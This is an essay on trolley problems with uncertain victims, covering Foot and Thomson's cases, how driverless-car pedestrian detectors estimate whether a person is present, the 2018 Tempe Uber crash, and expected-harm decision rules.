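# Trolley problems with uncertain victims, and how machines should choose between harms

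## The trolley problem and its versions with uncertain victims

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy about killing one person to save several others. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley (tram) is heading for five people, and someone at a lever can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think it is permissible to pull the lever but wrong to save the five by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, even though one person dies in both cases. Strictly speaking, the problem is to explain this difference. The English philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem.

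In all the classic cases, the person choosing knows who is on each track and what will happen to them. A machine that has to choose between harms, such as a driverless car about to hit something, has only sensor readings and the probabilities it can infer from them. Any definition of "person" that it applies to those readings will sometimes give the wrong answer. It is hard to say whether acting on such a definition can be ethical without knowing which features of a killing matter morally, and philosophers writing about trolley problems mostly argue about those features.

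### Foot's driver and Foot's judge

The trolley problem first appeared as an aside in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters is bound to die. She compares the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge does not know who committed the crime, and he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot assumes her readers will say the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most will be appalled by the idea of framing the innocent man. She adds that the corruption of justice does not fully explain this reaction, since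 we feel the same horror if a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal.

FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, points out that Foot used the driver's case to show that her theory of duties could handle it, not to pose a dilemma.

The rival theory was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers had used in arguments about abortion. It distinguishes what people intend, which strictly includes only their ends and the means they choose to reach them, from the other results they merely foresee. Under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm. The driver foresees the one man's death but does not need it to achieve his aim, whereas the judge does need his man to die.

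Foot once found this convincing, and she uses a counterexample to explain why she gave it up. Doctors could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot instead distinguishes negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to aid them, and holds that negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the doctors would be injuring one person in order to aid others. When applied to death, this becomes the distinction between killing and letting die.

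How much the gas case weakens double effect is debatable. Foot herself warns that nobody thinks harm is acceptable just because it is foreseen but not intended. In her example, merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers, even if no death was part of their plan. A defender of the doctrine can therefore agree that the doctors may not make the gas, but say that some other principle forbids it. The case does count against the idea that double effect explains all of these judgements by itself.

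### Thomson's switch, footbridge and loop

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, exposes a weakness in Foot's account by moving the choice from the driver to a bystander. The brakes have failed and the driver has fainted, but a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from the five and onto a track with one workman. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody, whereas if he throws the switch, he kills one. Thomson thinks he may throw it, and if so, it cannot be true that killing one is worse than letting five die. That principle was supposed to explain why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor and share his organs among five dying patients.

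In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very fat man, whose body would stop the trolley. Pushing him onto the track would save the five. Everyone Thomson had asked about the case said that this would be wrong.

Double effect seems plausible again here, because the man on the bridge is a means of stopping the trolley and the man on the side track is not. Thomson's test for this is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one had gone out of existence just before the agent acted. The agent could have done so at the switch but not on the bridge. Thomson then offers the loop case as a counterexample to the means principle. The side track curves round and rejoins the main track, so the trolley would reach the five from behind if the workman's body did not stop it. The agent needs the man, just as the surgeon needs his visitor. Thomson still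 judges that the agent may turn the trolley, because she thinks an extra stretch of track can hardly make a major moral difference. She admits that some people feel more discomfort about the loop than about the plain switch, and anyone who trusts that discomfort can keep the means principle and reject her verdict.

Thomson herself proposes that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes an existing threat endanger fewer people, and does so by steps that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley wrongs nobody if it happens to miss the workman. Thomson concedes that it is not clear to her why redirecting threats should be specially exempt. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), which Kamm discusses in her 2013 Tanner Lecture, Thomson came to think that the distinction between killing and letting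 die might make the problem disappear. She now denied that the bystander may throw the switch, as Lillehammer notes in the 2023 collection *The Trolley Problem*. FitzPatrick argues in the same collection that she should have kept her earlier view, and others hold that the bystander is required to throw the switch. Philosophers therefore disagree about this easy case even when every fact is fixed.

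### Constraints, and two senses of "ought"

Most of them do share the idea of a constraint: a moral rule against a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when the act would have better results. Frances Kamm, whom Lillehammer quotes, sees the problem as a challenge to say what form the constraint on "harming non-threatening people to produce greater goods" takes. Some philosophers think such constraints are absolute, while others think they give way when enough lives are at stake. Foot deliberately leaves open which view is right.

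A constraint is easy to apply when an agent knows that an act will kill an innocent person, but when the agent does not know, the question of what it ought to do can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates these meanings with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

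In the fact-relative sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the evidence-relative sense, she ought to prescribe A, even though she can be certain that A is wrong in the fact-relative sense, because one of B and C would do better. What one ought to do on the evidence therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on how likely each option is to be right given the facts.

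The encyclopedia also distinguishes what an agent ought to do given its beliefs from what it ought to do given its evidence. The two can differ when the agent's confidence does not fit the evidence. For example, a machine's camera image might support a 30% chance that a shape is a man, while its software assigns a 2% chance. A choice that is reasonable at 2% can still be wrong given the evidence.

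### What the cases stipulate away

In *What does matter?*, Stanford law professor Barbara Fried (2012) lists four features that nearly all trolley cases share. The consequences of each option are certain, the agents are individuals rather than institutions, and the possible victims are identifiable people close at hand. The choice also comes only once, so nobody asks whether the principle behind it would still be acceptable if people applied it a great many times. Fried argues that principles built on such cases give no guidance on useful activities, such as driving, that put some as yet unidentified people at some risk, though these activities cause almost all the harm outside crime.

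A driverless car departs from every item on Fried's list. A company writes the decision rule and installs it in a whole fleet, where it runs on uncertain data at many crossings. The victims are harder to classify, because the people the rule may kill are unidentified when engineers write it, as Fried says, but when it runs there is one particular shape in the road ahead. The trolley cases leave out the question of which of these moments should govern the judgement.

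Foot anticipated part of this. She admits that outside the thought experiment, the one man's death would rarely be a certainty. He might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel, and the driver would not then climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, by contrast, has to make sure that his man dies, so the death is almost certain. Aiming at a death and being sure of it therefore tend to go together. Foot deliberately set the uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming matters in itself, and because some outcomes in medicine are certain.

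That is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves others to add the uncertainty back. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless attempt some of this in Lillehammer's collection, where they treat imposing a risk as a kind of harm and defend a probabilistic version of double effect. Fried's description of the cases seems right, but her conclusion that principles drawn from them cannot help us understand risk is still disputed.

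### One track, one lever, five kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can be added back to the switch case in several places. In each version below, a trolley is heading for five people who are certain to be on the main track, and a machine controls the lever that would divert it to the side track. If the machine does not pull the lever, the five die.

In one version of the trolley problem, a workman is certainly on the side track, but the lever may jam. Pulling it either saves the five and kills the workman, or fails and leaves the five to die, so the chance of killing the one equals the chance of saving the five. Jordan, in *Ethics & Uncertainty* (2019), tried a related case on his friends, in which the trolley has a brake with a 50% chance of stopping it and there is no time to use both brake and lever. Most of them chose the brake, even after he pointed out that this meant 2.5 expected deaths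 rather than one. A group of friends is a small, informal sample, and Jordan doesn't claim otherwise. He wonders whether uncertainty introduces hope or removes some of the responsibility.

In another version, the lever works but the side track may be empty. The track runs into fog, men work there on some days, and the sensors can't establish whether anyone is there now. Pulling the lever will certainly save the five and may harm nobody. Unlike in the jammed-lever case, only the harm is uncertain. It would be worse if the uncertainty were about the main track. Thomson imagines a bystander who turns the trolley onto one man when nobody is on the main track, killing him without saving anyone. A machine that diverted the trolley because it wrongly detected five people ahead would do the same.

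Next, suppose that something is definitely standing on the side track, upright and about the height of a man. It may be a workman, or it may be a work jacket hung on a post. The important quantity here is the case probability, p, which is the probability, on the machine's evidence, that this particular object is a person. It measures the chance of a death, not its severity. If p is 0.3, pulling the lever will either kill a man (a 30% chance) or ruin a jacket (a 70% chance).

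This version is close to the origins of the trolley problem. Foot's essay begins with doubt about whether a fetus is a human being that we must treat as such, and she used examples about adults and children to set that doubt aside. More information about the fetus might not settle it, because people can agree on every fact about a fetus and still disagree about its moral standing. The jacket on the post, however, raises a question of fact that a better camera could answer.

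In a fourth version, the machine is certain that a person is on the side track but not what he has done. He may be a workman, or he may have set the trolley going to kill the five. Thomson mentions a similar possibility in passing, as a "moral risk" that anyone at a switch runs: the five might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who have tied the one man to the other track, hoping that somebody will turn the trolley onto him. Kamm's formula protects people who are not threatening anyone, so the constraint may not cover an attacker, or may cover him less strictly. The relevant probability is then the probability that he is innocent, which is separate from p (here, p is 1).

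In a final version, the side track forks further on, with a workman on each branch, and chance decides which way the trolley goes. Pulling the lever will kill exactly one of them, but nobody can say which before the trolley reaches the fork, and each man faces a risk of one half. Foot gives a large-scale example of the same thing on her first page. We think it acceptable to raise the level of education in a country even when statistics predict that more suicides will follow, since nobody can name the victims in advance, though we would never pick out people to kill for cancer research.

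Giving the machine a complete and correct list of who and what is on the tracks, including what each person has done, would end the uncertainty in some of these versions and leave it unchanged in others.

| What is uncertain | What pulling the lever may do | Would the list settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lever works | Save five and kill one, or change nothing | No |
| Whether anyone is on the side track | Save five and kill one, or save five and kill nobody | Yes |
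| Whether the shape is a person | Save five and kill one, or save five and destroy an object | Yes |
| Whether the person is an attacker | Save five and kill an innocent man, or save five and kill an attacker | Yes |
| Which person the trolley will hit | Save five and kill one of two people | No |

The unclear shape and the possible attacker are problems of identification in the strict sense, because something is there but its identity is uncertain. The foggy track is a problem of detection, but detection is hard to separate from identification, because a machine that reports an empty track has usually classified whatever it detected as something other than a person. The jammed lever and the fork involve uncertainty about what will happen, so a better definition of "person" would not help a machine with either.

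Two more symbols express Foot's and Thomson's disagreement in numbers. The first is the weight on killing, k, which is the number of deaths allowed to happen that count as equal to one death the agent causes. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing and letting die sets k at 1. At Thomson's switch, where all the outcomes are certain, doing nothing weighs 5 and pulling the lever weighs k. The usual verdict that the bystander may pull the lever therefore requires k to be no more than 5. But pushing the man off the footbridge is usually judged wrong, which requires k to be above 5. No single value of k gives both judgements, which is Thomson's objection to Foot in arithmetical form. Anyone who uses k must either let it vary with how the killing happens or add a constraint that is not a weight.

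For Foot's driver, k makes no difference, because he kills whatever he does and the comparison is 5k against k. Thomson noticed how odd it is that a driver who runs into the five by "just sitting there, doing nothing" has still killed them. A driverless car that is already moving looks more like the driver than like the bystander.

The other symbol, t, is for constraints. If a constraint against killing innocent people forbade every act with a one in a million chance of killing one, it would forbid driving. One answer is to set a risk threshold, t, and forbid any act whose probability of violating a constraint is above t, whatever its benefits. With t at 0.1, the constraint would rule out sending the trolley at an innocent-looking shape with a p of 0.3, but not one with a p of 0.05. Unlike k, t gives the same answer however many people are on the main track. A k large enough to outweigh five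 people there may not outweigh fifty, but the threshold treats both cases the same way.

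## How a machine estimates whether a person is there

A risk threshold of 0.1 is no use to a machine that cannot tell a p of 0.3 from a p of 0.05. The machine has to infer p from reflected light and radio waves in several steps, and a mistake at one step carries over into the next.

### From sensor reading to tracked object

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out these steps in its 2019 report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The raw readings from such sensors are only distances, speeds and coloured pixels, and they don't mark where one object ends and another begins.

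Detection software groups some of the sensor readings into a single object, separate from the road and the buildings behind it. In a camera image, it draws a box around the object. Classification software then adds a label. Uber's system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for unknown objects. Tracking software links the detections over time to work out the object's speed and heading, which the system uses to predict where the object will go.

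Detectors that work on images also attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each detection. Engineers choose a cut-off, and the software discards everything that scores below it. A high cut-off gets rid of false alarms but also loses some real people. (The cut-off applies to scores and is an engineering setting, whereas the risk threshold t is a moral limit on probabilities.)

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a car whose software is 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that the car's blind spot is clear. Only the 90% is an estimate of whether a person is there. If the 70% is conditional on her being there, the chance that a person will run into the road is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The 70% also depends on the software classifying the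 object as a pedestrian, because a fixed object such as a lamp post cannot run into the road.

### Written definitions and learned categories

"A living human being" is a good enough definition of a person for most drivers. But a camera cannot detect that something is alive or human, so an engineer defining a person in software has to use features the sensors can pick up. The rule might define a person as an upright shape between one and two metres tall, with two legs, moving no faster than running speed.

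Early pedestrian detectors relied on features that engineers chose by hand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, note that deep learning has since replaced this approach. A training procedure now adjusts a neural network until the boxes it draws around pedestrians match those that human annotators drew on a large set of street images. Nobody writes a definition of "person", so the network's category is whatever pattern in the pixels best reproduces the annotators' boxes.

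Both methods can detect an adult walking along a pavement, but they are less reliable in less typical cases. The written rule misses someone lying in the road because they are not upright, and a network may miss them too if nearly everyone in its training images was standing. If someone is pushing a bicycle, the frame may hide the legs that the rule requires, and a network may classify the shape as a cyclist rather than a pedestrian. A bear costume doesn't change a person's height or gait much, so the rule might still work, while a network that relies on faces and clothes might not. A life-size poster of a man is likely to cause a false alarm, because it has the right outline for the rule and the right appearance for the network. Ruling it out may take another kind of measurement, such as a lidar reading of a flat surface.

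These failures come from the substitute definition that the machine is able to apply, not from a dispute about what a person is. Everyone agrees that the man in the bear costume is a person and that the poster is not. An engineer can find a gap in a written rule by reading it and can add a clause to cover it, although the new clause may have its own exceptions. A learned category has no text to read, so engineers find its gaps by testing the network on cases they have thought of, or when it fails on the road.

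### Accuracy and case probability

Suppose that a detector flags 99% of people and 1% of other objects. The probability that a flagged object is a person depends on how common people are where the machine is working, and is 99% only if people are as common there as other objects.

Consider 100,000 objects along a motorway where one object in 1,000 is a person. The detector flags 99 of the 100 people and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged objects are people, so the probability p that a flagged object is a person is about 9%. Outside a school at the end of the day, half of 100,000 objects might be people. The same detector flags 49,500 of the 50,000 people and 500 of the 50,000 other objects, so p is 99%.

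Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If b is the share of objects that are people (the base rate), then for a flagged object

p = 0.99b / (0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)).

The detector's accuracy is 99% in both places. Even a useless detector can have high accuracy, since software that never flagged anything would correctly classify 99.9% of the objects on the motorway while missing every person there.

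Objects that the detector does not flag also have a p. Outside the school, 500 of the 50,000 unflagged objects are people, so p is 1%. On the motorway, it is about 1 in 99,000. With the same detector, a car that treats every unflagged object as harmless to hit therefore takes about a thousand times more risk per object outside the school than on the motorway. For a flagged object, a p of 9% may be ample reason to brake, depending on how the machine weighs the possible harms.

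### When a score can serve as a probability

The confidence score a network learns to produce may not match the probability that an object is a person, so engineers can use it as p only if it is calibrated. To check this, they gather objects with similar scores and count how many are people. If 1,000 objects score about 0.3 and 300 are people, the scores at that level are calibrated. If 600 are people, a machine that used the score as p would underestimate the chance of a death by half.

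A detector can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell people from objects. If one in every thousand things on the motorway were a person, a detector that scored everything 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't pick out the people. Another detector might separate the two perfectly by giving every person 0.4 and every object 0.2, but it would be badly calibrated, because the correct probabilities would be 1 and 0.

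A detector can also lose its calibration when the machine moves somewhere new. Suppose engineers calibrate it outside the school, where 99% of flagged objects are people, so that each flagged object gets a score of 0.99. On the motorway, flagged objects will still score 0.99, but only 9% of them will be people. People look the same in both places but are much rarer on the motorway, and the score doesn't reflect this unless engineers supply the new base rate.

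The 99% detection rate in the formula may also no longer hold when people's appearance changes. If the detector outside the school misses 40% of people after dark instead of 1%, while its false alarms stay the same, the p of an unflagged object rises from 1% to about 29%. A network that learned mostly from daylight images may still give low scores to these people, because its training has not linked their dim outlines to the label "person".

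The 40% figure is invented, but some detectors do worse. Li and colleagues found that ALFNet, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 27% of adults by day and 65% at night. Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 4.5% by day and 6.8% at night, so how much darkness worsens detection depends heavily on the detector.

### Which people detectors miss

In a 2025 journal article, Li and colleagues tested eight research detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Annotators labeled the pedestrians by sex and as adults or children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. At night, they missed 63% of children and 38% of adults. Li and colleagues think size may explain the gap, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors have trouble with small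 objects in general.

A detector that misses fewer people can still spread its misses less evenly between adults and children. PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, while Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. Children are safer with Cascade R-CNN, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. Whether such uneven errors are acceptable is a moral question.

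Posture also affects detection. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities, showing 194,909 pedestrians. With a cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. They missed people in side view 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it. This is worrying because someone in side view is often crossing in front of the car. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs straight and together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. When something hid an ankle, knee or hip, as a parked car might, the miss rate was 21 points higher. A learned category can evidently fail even for someone in ordinary clothes standing at a kerb.

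The cut-off mattered more than most of these differences. YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, missed 6% of people when there was no cut-off and 62% when the cut-off was 0.75. Extra training on pedestrian images reduced its misses to 3% with no cut-off but raised them from 20% to 23% at a cut-off of 0.25, because more real people now had scores below that level. If engineers keep the same cut-off for a new version of a detector, it may therefore miss people the old version found.

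Evidence on whether skin tone affects detection is mixed. In 2023, *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*, an article in The Engineer about the *Bias Behind the Wheel* project, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. A later version of the study reports almost equal average miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned and 29.71% for dark-skinned pedestrians. Three of the four general object detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. At night, the average miss rates were 47% for light-skinned and 44% for dark-skinned pedestrians, and the overall difference was again not significant.

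Skin tone may still matter, because the labels covered only 3,513 people from one American dataset, and only 789 of them were dark-skinned. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, who found 2.8% lower precision (the share of detections that are correct) for darker-skinned people in low light. In face detection, a related task, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reviews several earlier studies and reports that dark-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage. Skin tone is also hard to measure from a photograph. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) point out in *TrustSkin* that lighting strongly affects the measurement, so a comparison at night may partly sort people by how well lit they were.

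Neither pedestrian study measured calibration, which requires counting false alarms as well as misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues explain that a false alarm has no posture to record, because no person is there. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so a detection outside their labels might still have been a real person. The studies therefore supply miss rates but not the false-alarm rates that are also needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Their miss rates are also not those of robotaxis, because the studies tested research detectors on still images, whereas a car can combine cameras with radar and lidar and follow an object over time.

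### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car combined sensor readings over time, but it still hit and killed the woman in Tempe. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when she walked across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did next.

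| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
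| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. With no record of her movement, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, the software combined her latest positions with a goal it assigned to objects of that kind. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along the lane. The predictions therefore switched between standing still and moving along the road, while she walked steadily across it.

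Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. To predict that one would cross, it had to rely on the person's observed speed, and the label "pedestrian" had to stay the same for long enough. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

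The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system was designed not to brake hard if this would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and she died at the scene. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, so the software's errors are only part of the explanation.

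The labels were less wrong about what mattered morally than they might seem. By 2.6 seconds before the impact, the software had labeled her a bicycle. This was the wrong label for predicting her path, but it implied that a person was there, because a bicycle moving along a road nearly always has a person with it. A machine that must choose between harms needs the probability that an object is, or contains, a person of any kind, and this can be high even when the score for "pedestrian" is low.

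The car also did not need to know what she was to avoid her. An object crossing the road at walking pace is worth braking for whether it is a woman, a cyclist or a shopping trolley. Uncertainty about her identity did so much damage because Uber's software relied on an object's label to predict its movement. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing away from junctions. Uber reported that when it ran the crash data through software from September 2018, the system recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

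### Choosing the inputs

Uber's engineers had decided what information their software would keep and which kinds of behaviour it would allow for. In *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, Lundgren (2021) argues that such decisions are ethical as well as technical. He argues against the view that philosophers can first work out what to do in idealised cases, where all the facts are known, and then leave the uncertainty to a theory of rational choice.

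He imagines a machine that applies the correct moral theory perfectly. Suppose the right choice can depend on three facts, A, B and C, but the machine has inputs only for A and B. If two situations differ only in C, and C makes a moral difference, the machine will treat them alike and get at least one of them wrong. Improving its moral theory will not help. Somebody has to decide whether the machine should have an input for C.

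That input may have drawbacks, as Lundgren shows with what he calls the grandma problem. Suppose the right choice in a crash depends on whether someone is a grandmother. The car could look for an old woman in a picture, but some grandmothers are young, and some old women have no grandchildren. Face recognition linked to a database of families would be more accurate, but it would also make every car part of a mass surveillance system. More inputs also cost money, take time to process when a car may have only a second, and tend to make a system harder for people to understand when it goes wrong.

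Designers therefore have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, and what harms they may risk to reduce it. In Lundgren's more ordinary example, how fast a car may drive past a row of parked vans depends partly on how reliably it can identify what comes out from between them. How reliable it must be is a moral question, and the answer changes if the engineers add a better sensor.

A defender of the view Lundgren attacks could reply that surveillance and delay are further harms, which designers can weigh together with deaths and injuries. Lundgren discusses the philosopher Geoff Keeling, who had recommended first settling what is valuable and then maximising its expected amount. Lundgren objects that nobody can assign probabilities to facts nobody has thought of, and that choosing a rule for such cases is itself an ethical choice. The reply seems right about surveillance, which designers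 can foresee, but weaker about facts they haven't thought of. Even if it succeeds completely, designers will still be weighing harms when they choose the inputs, which is enough for Lundgren's main conclusion.

Sometimes the moral objection is to using information rather than to collecting it. Goodall imagines a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that always minimised harm would hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, and Goodall suggests that designers might have to exclude helmets from the decision. Excluding them would stop the car from penalising the rider for taking precautions, but it wouldn't protect his privacy, because the camera would still record the helmet.

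## Weighing each harm by its probability

Once a machine has a probability for each shape, it needs a rule for choosing between its options. The simplest rule is to minimise expected harm. For each option, the machine lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the harm in each by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the lowest total. This is expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, with harms in place of benefits.

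The rule judges a choice on the evidence available at the time, so a bad choice is still bad if it happens to turn out well. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it, despite a 50% risk that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds, so anyone who judges acts only by their actual results must conclude that she chose rightly, but few people would agree.

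### The condition for diverting

Suppose five shapes stand on the main track, each with a probability p of being a person, and one shape stands on the side track with a probability q of being a person. The trolley kills any person it hits, and the objects are worth nothing. If the machine leaves the lever alone, the expected number of deaths is 5p. If it pulls the lever, the expected number is q, but the machine will have caused that death, so it counts k times over. Minimising expected harm therefore means diverting the trolley when

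5p > kq.

If p is 0.3 and q is 1, the expected number of deaths on the main track is 1.5, and a workman is certainly on the side track. When k is 1, diverting has a weight of 1, which is less than 1.5, so the machine pulls the lever. When k is 2, the weight rises to 2 and the machine leaves the lever alone.

At Thomson's switch, where p and q are both 1, the machine would divert the trolley for any k below 5. Here the limit drops to 1.5, so someone who regards killing as twice as bad as letting die can turn the trolley at Thomson's switch but should leave it alone here. If instead the five are certainly people and q is 0.3, the limit rises to about 16.7. If all six shapes have the same probability of being people, that probability cancels out and the limit is 5 again, however small it is.

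Errors in p can change the decision. If 60% of the objects scored at 0.3 are really people, as in the earlier example of poor calibration, the expected number of deaths on the main track is 3, not 1.5. With k at 2, a machine that trusts the score will leave the lever alone when it should pull it. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, warns risk analysts against the "tuxedo syndrome", in which they behave as though they were at a roulette table, with every probability known, when they are more like explorers entering a jungle. It is easy to make the same mistake with a detector's score, because 0.30 looks equally exact whether or not the detector is well calibrated.

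### Acting on the likeliest label

A simpler method is to give each shape its most probable label and treat that label as certain. At a p of 0.3, the machine labels all five shapes "object". It therefore counts no people on the main track and never diverts the trolley onto the workman, whatever the value of k. With fifty such shapes, there would be 15 expected deaths, but the machine would still count no people. If p rose to 0.51, it would count all fifty shapes as people.

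Rounding off has some merit. Hansson argues in his 2004 paper that people cannot keep every uncertainty in mind, so they have to treat many probable things as settled. But they treat them as uncertain again when more is at stake. Someone who has just checked a revolver may say he knows it is empty, and still object when somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. A machine that discards the 30% when it assigns the label cannot reconsider it when the stakes rise.

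Jackson's case of Jill and the three drugs shows what is wrong with the reasoning. If Jill did whatever was most likely to be right given the facts, she would rule out drug A, which is safe but certain not to be the best. She would give John B or C, either of which is as likely to kill him as to clear up his skin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on moral decision-making assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Drug A then has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. On this scale, Jill should prescribe B instead of A only if she is more than 95% sure that it is the cure. That threshold seems too low, because −100 makes John's death only as bad as curing his skin is good. If death counts as −10,000, she has to be more than 99.9% sure.

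How sure Jill has to be depends on what happens if she is wrong, and the same is true when identifying the shapes on the track. Mistaking a jacket for a man and mistaking a man for a jacket are each a single labeling error, but one can do much more harm than the other. Which label is most likely doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Shared errors

The figure of 5p is correct whether or not the identities of the five shapes are connected, but a connection changes how likely each possible number of people is. If the errors are independent, finding out that one shape is a jacket reveals nothing about the other four, and the chance that none of the five is a person is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. That chance rises to 70% if the five shapes look alike and are either all workmen or all jackets that the workmen have hung on posts.

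| People on the main track | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 70% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 30% |
| Expected deaths if the trolley goes straight on | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Hansson's 2005 paper gives an engineering example of the same problem. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year, the chance of both failing is 1 in 250,000, but only if the failures are independent. Poor maintenance or a very high temperature could disable both. A machine classifying five shapes in fog uses the same camera and network for all of them, so its errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

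The expected-harm rule treats the two columns of the table alike. When k is 1, the machine diverts the trolley in both cases, even though there is a 70% chance that it kills a man to save five jackets when the error is shared. Whether the rule should treat the columns alike depends on whether it is reasonable to be risk-averse and accept a worse total on average to avoid the worst outcomes.

In "Risk" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), Hansson objects that expected utility leaves no room for a common kind of caution about disasters. If all deaths count equally, it rules out preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because the first option has more expected deaths (0.001 compared with 0.0005). Yet it does not seem unreasonable to accept more expected deaths to make a disaster less likely.

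The machine can allow for this by treating harm as growing faster than the number of deaths. Expected utility theory permits this because it doesn't require twice as many deaths to be exactly twice as bad. If harm is the square of the number of deaths on the main track, leaving the lever alone has an expected harm of 3.3 when the errors are independent and 7.5 when they are shared. With k at 5, the machine would divert the trolley only when the errors are shared.

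But squaring the number of deaths makes the fifth death count nine times as much as the first, even though the fifth man loses no more than the first. It also leads to more deaths when the choice comes up often. In a million choices between Hansson's two risks, a cautious policy would lead to about 1,000 deaths, compared with about 500 if expected deaths were minimised.

Hansson accepts this argument for large numbers. If compulsory seat belts would reduce the expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will actually die each year. He denies that the argument applies to a single choice between a 0.001 chance of fifty deaths and a 0.1 chance of one, because the outcome of one choice can't average out. It does apply if the choice is one of many made under the same policy. The cars in a fleet all follow the same rule, so the case against risk aversion is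 stronger for a manufacturer than for a bystander who chooses only once.

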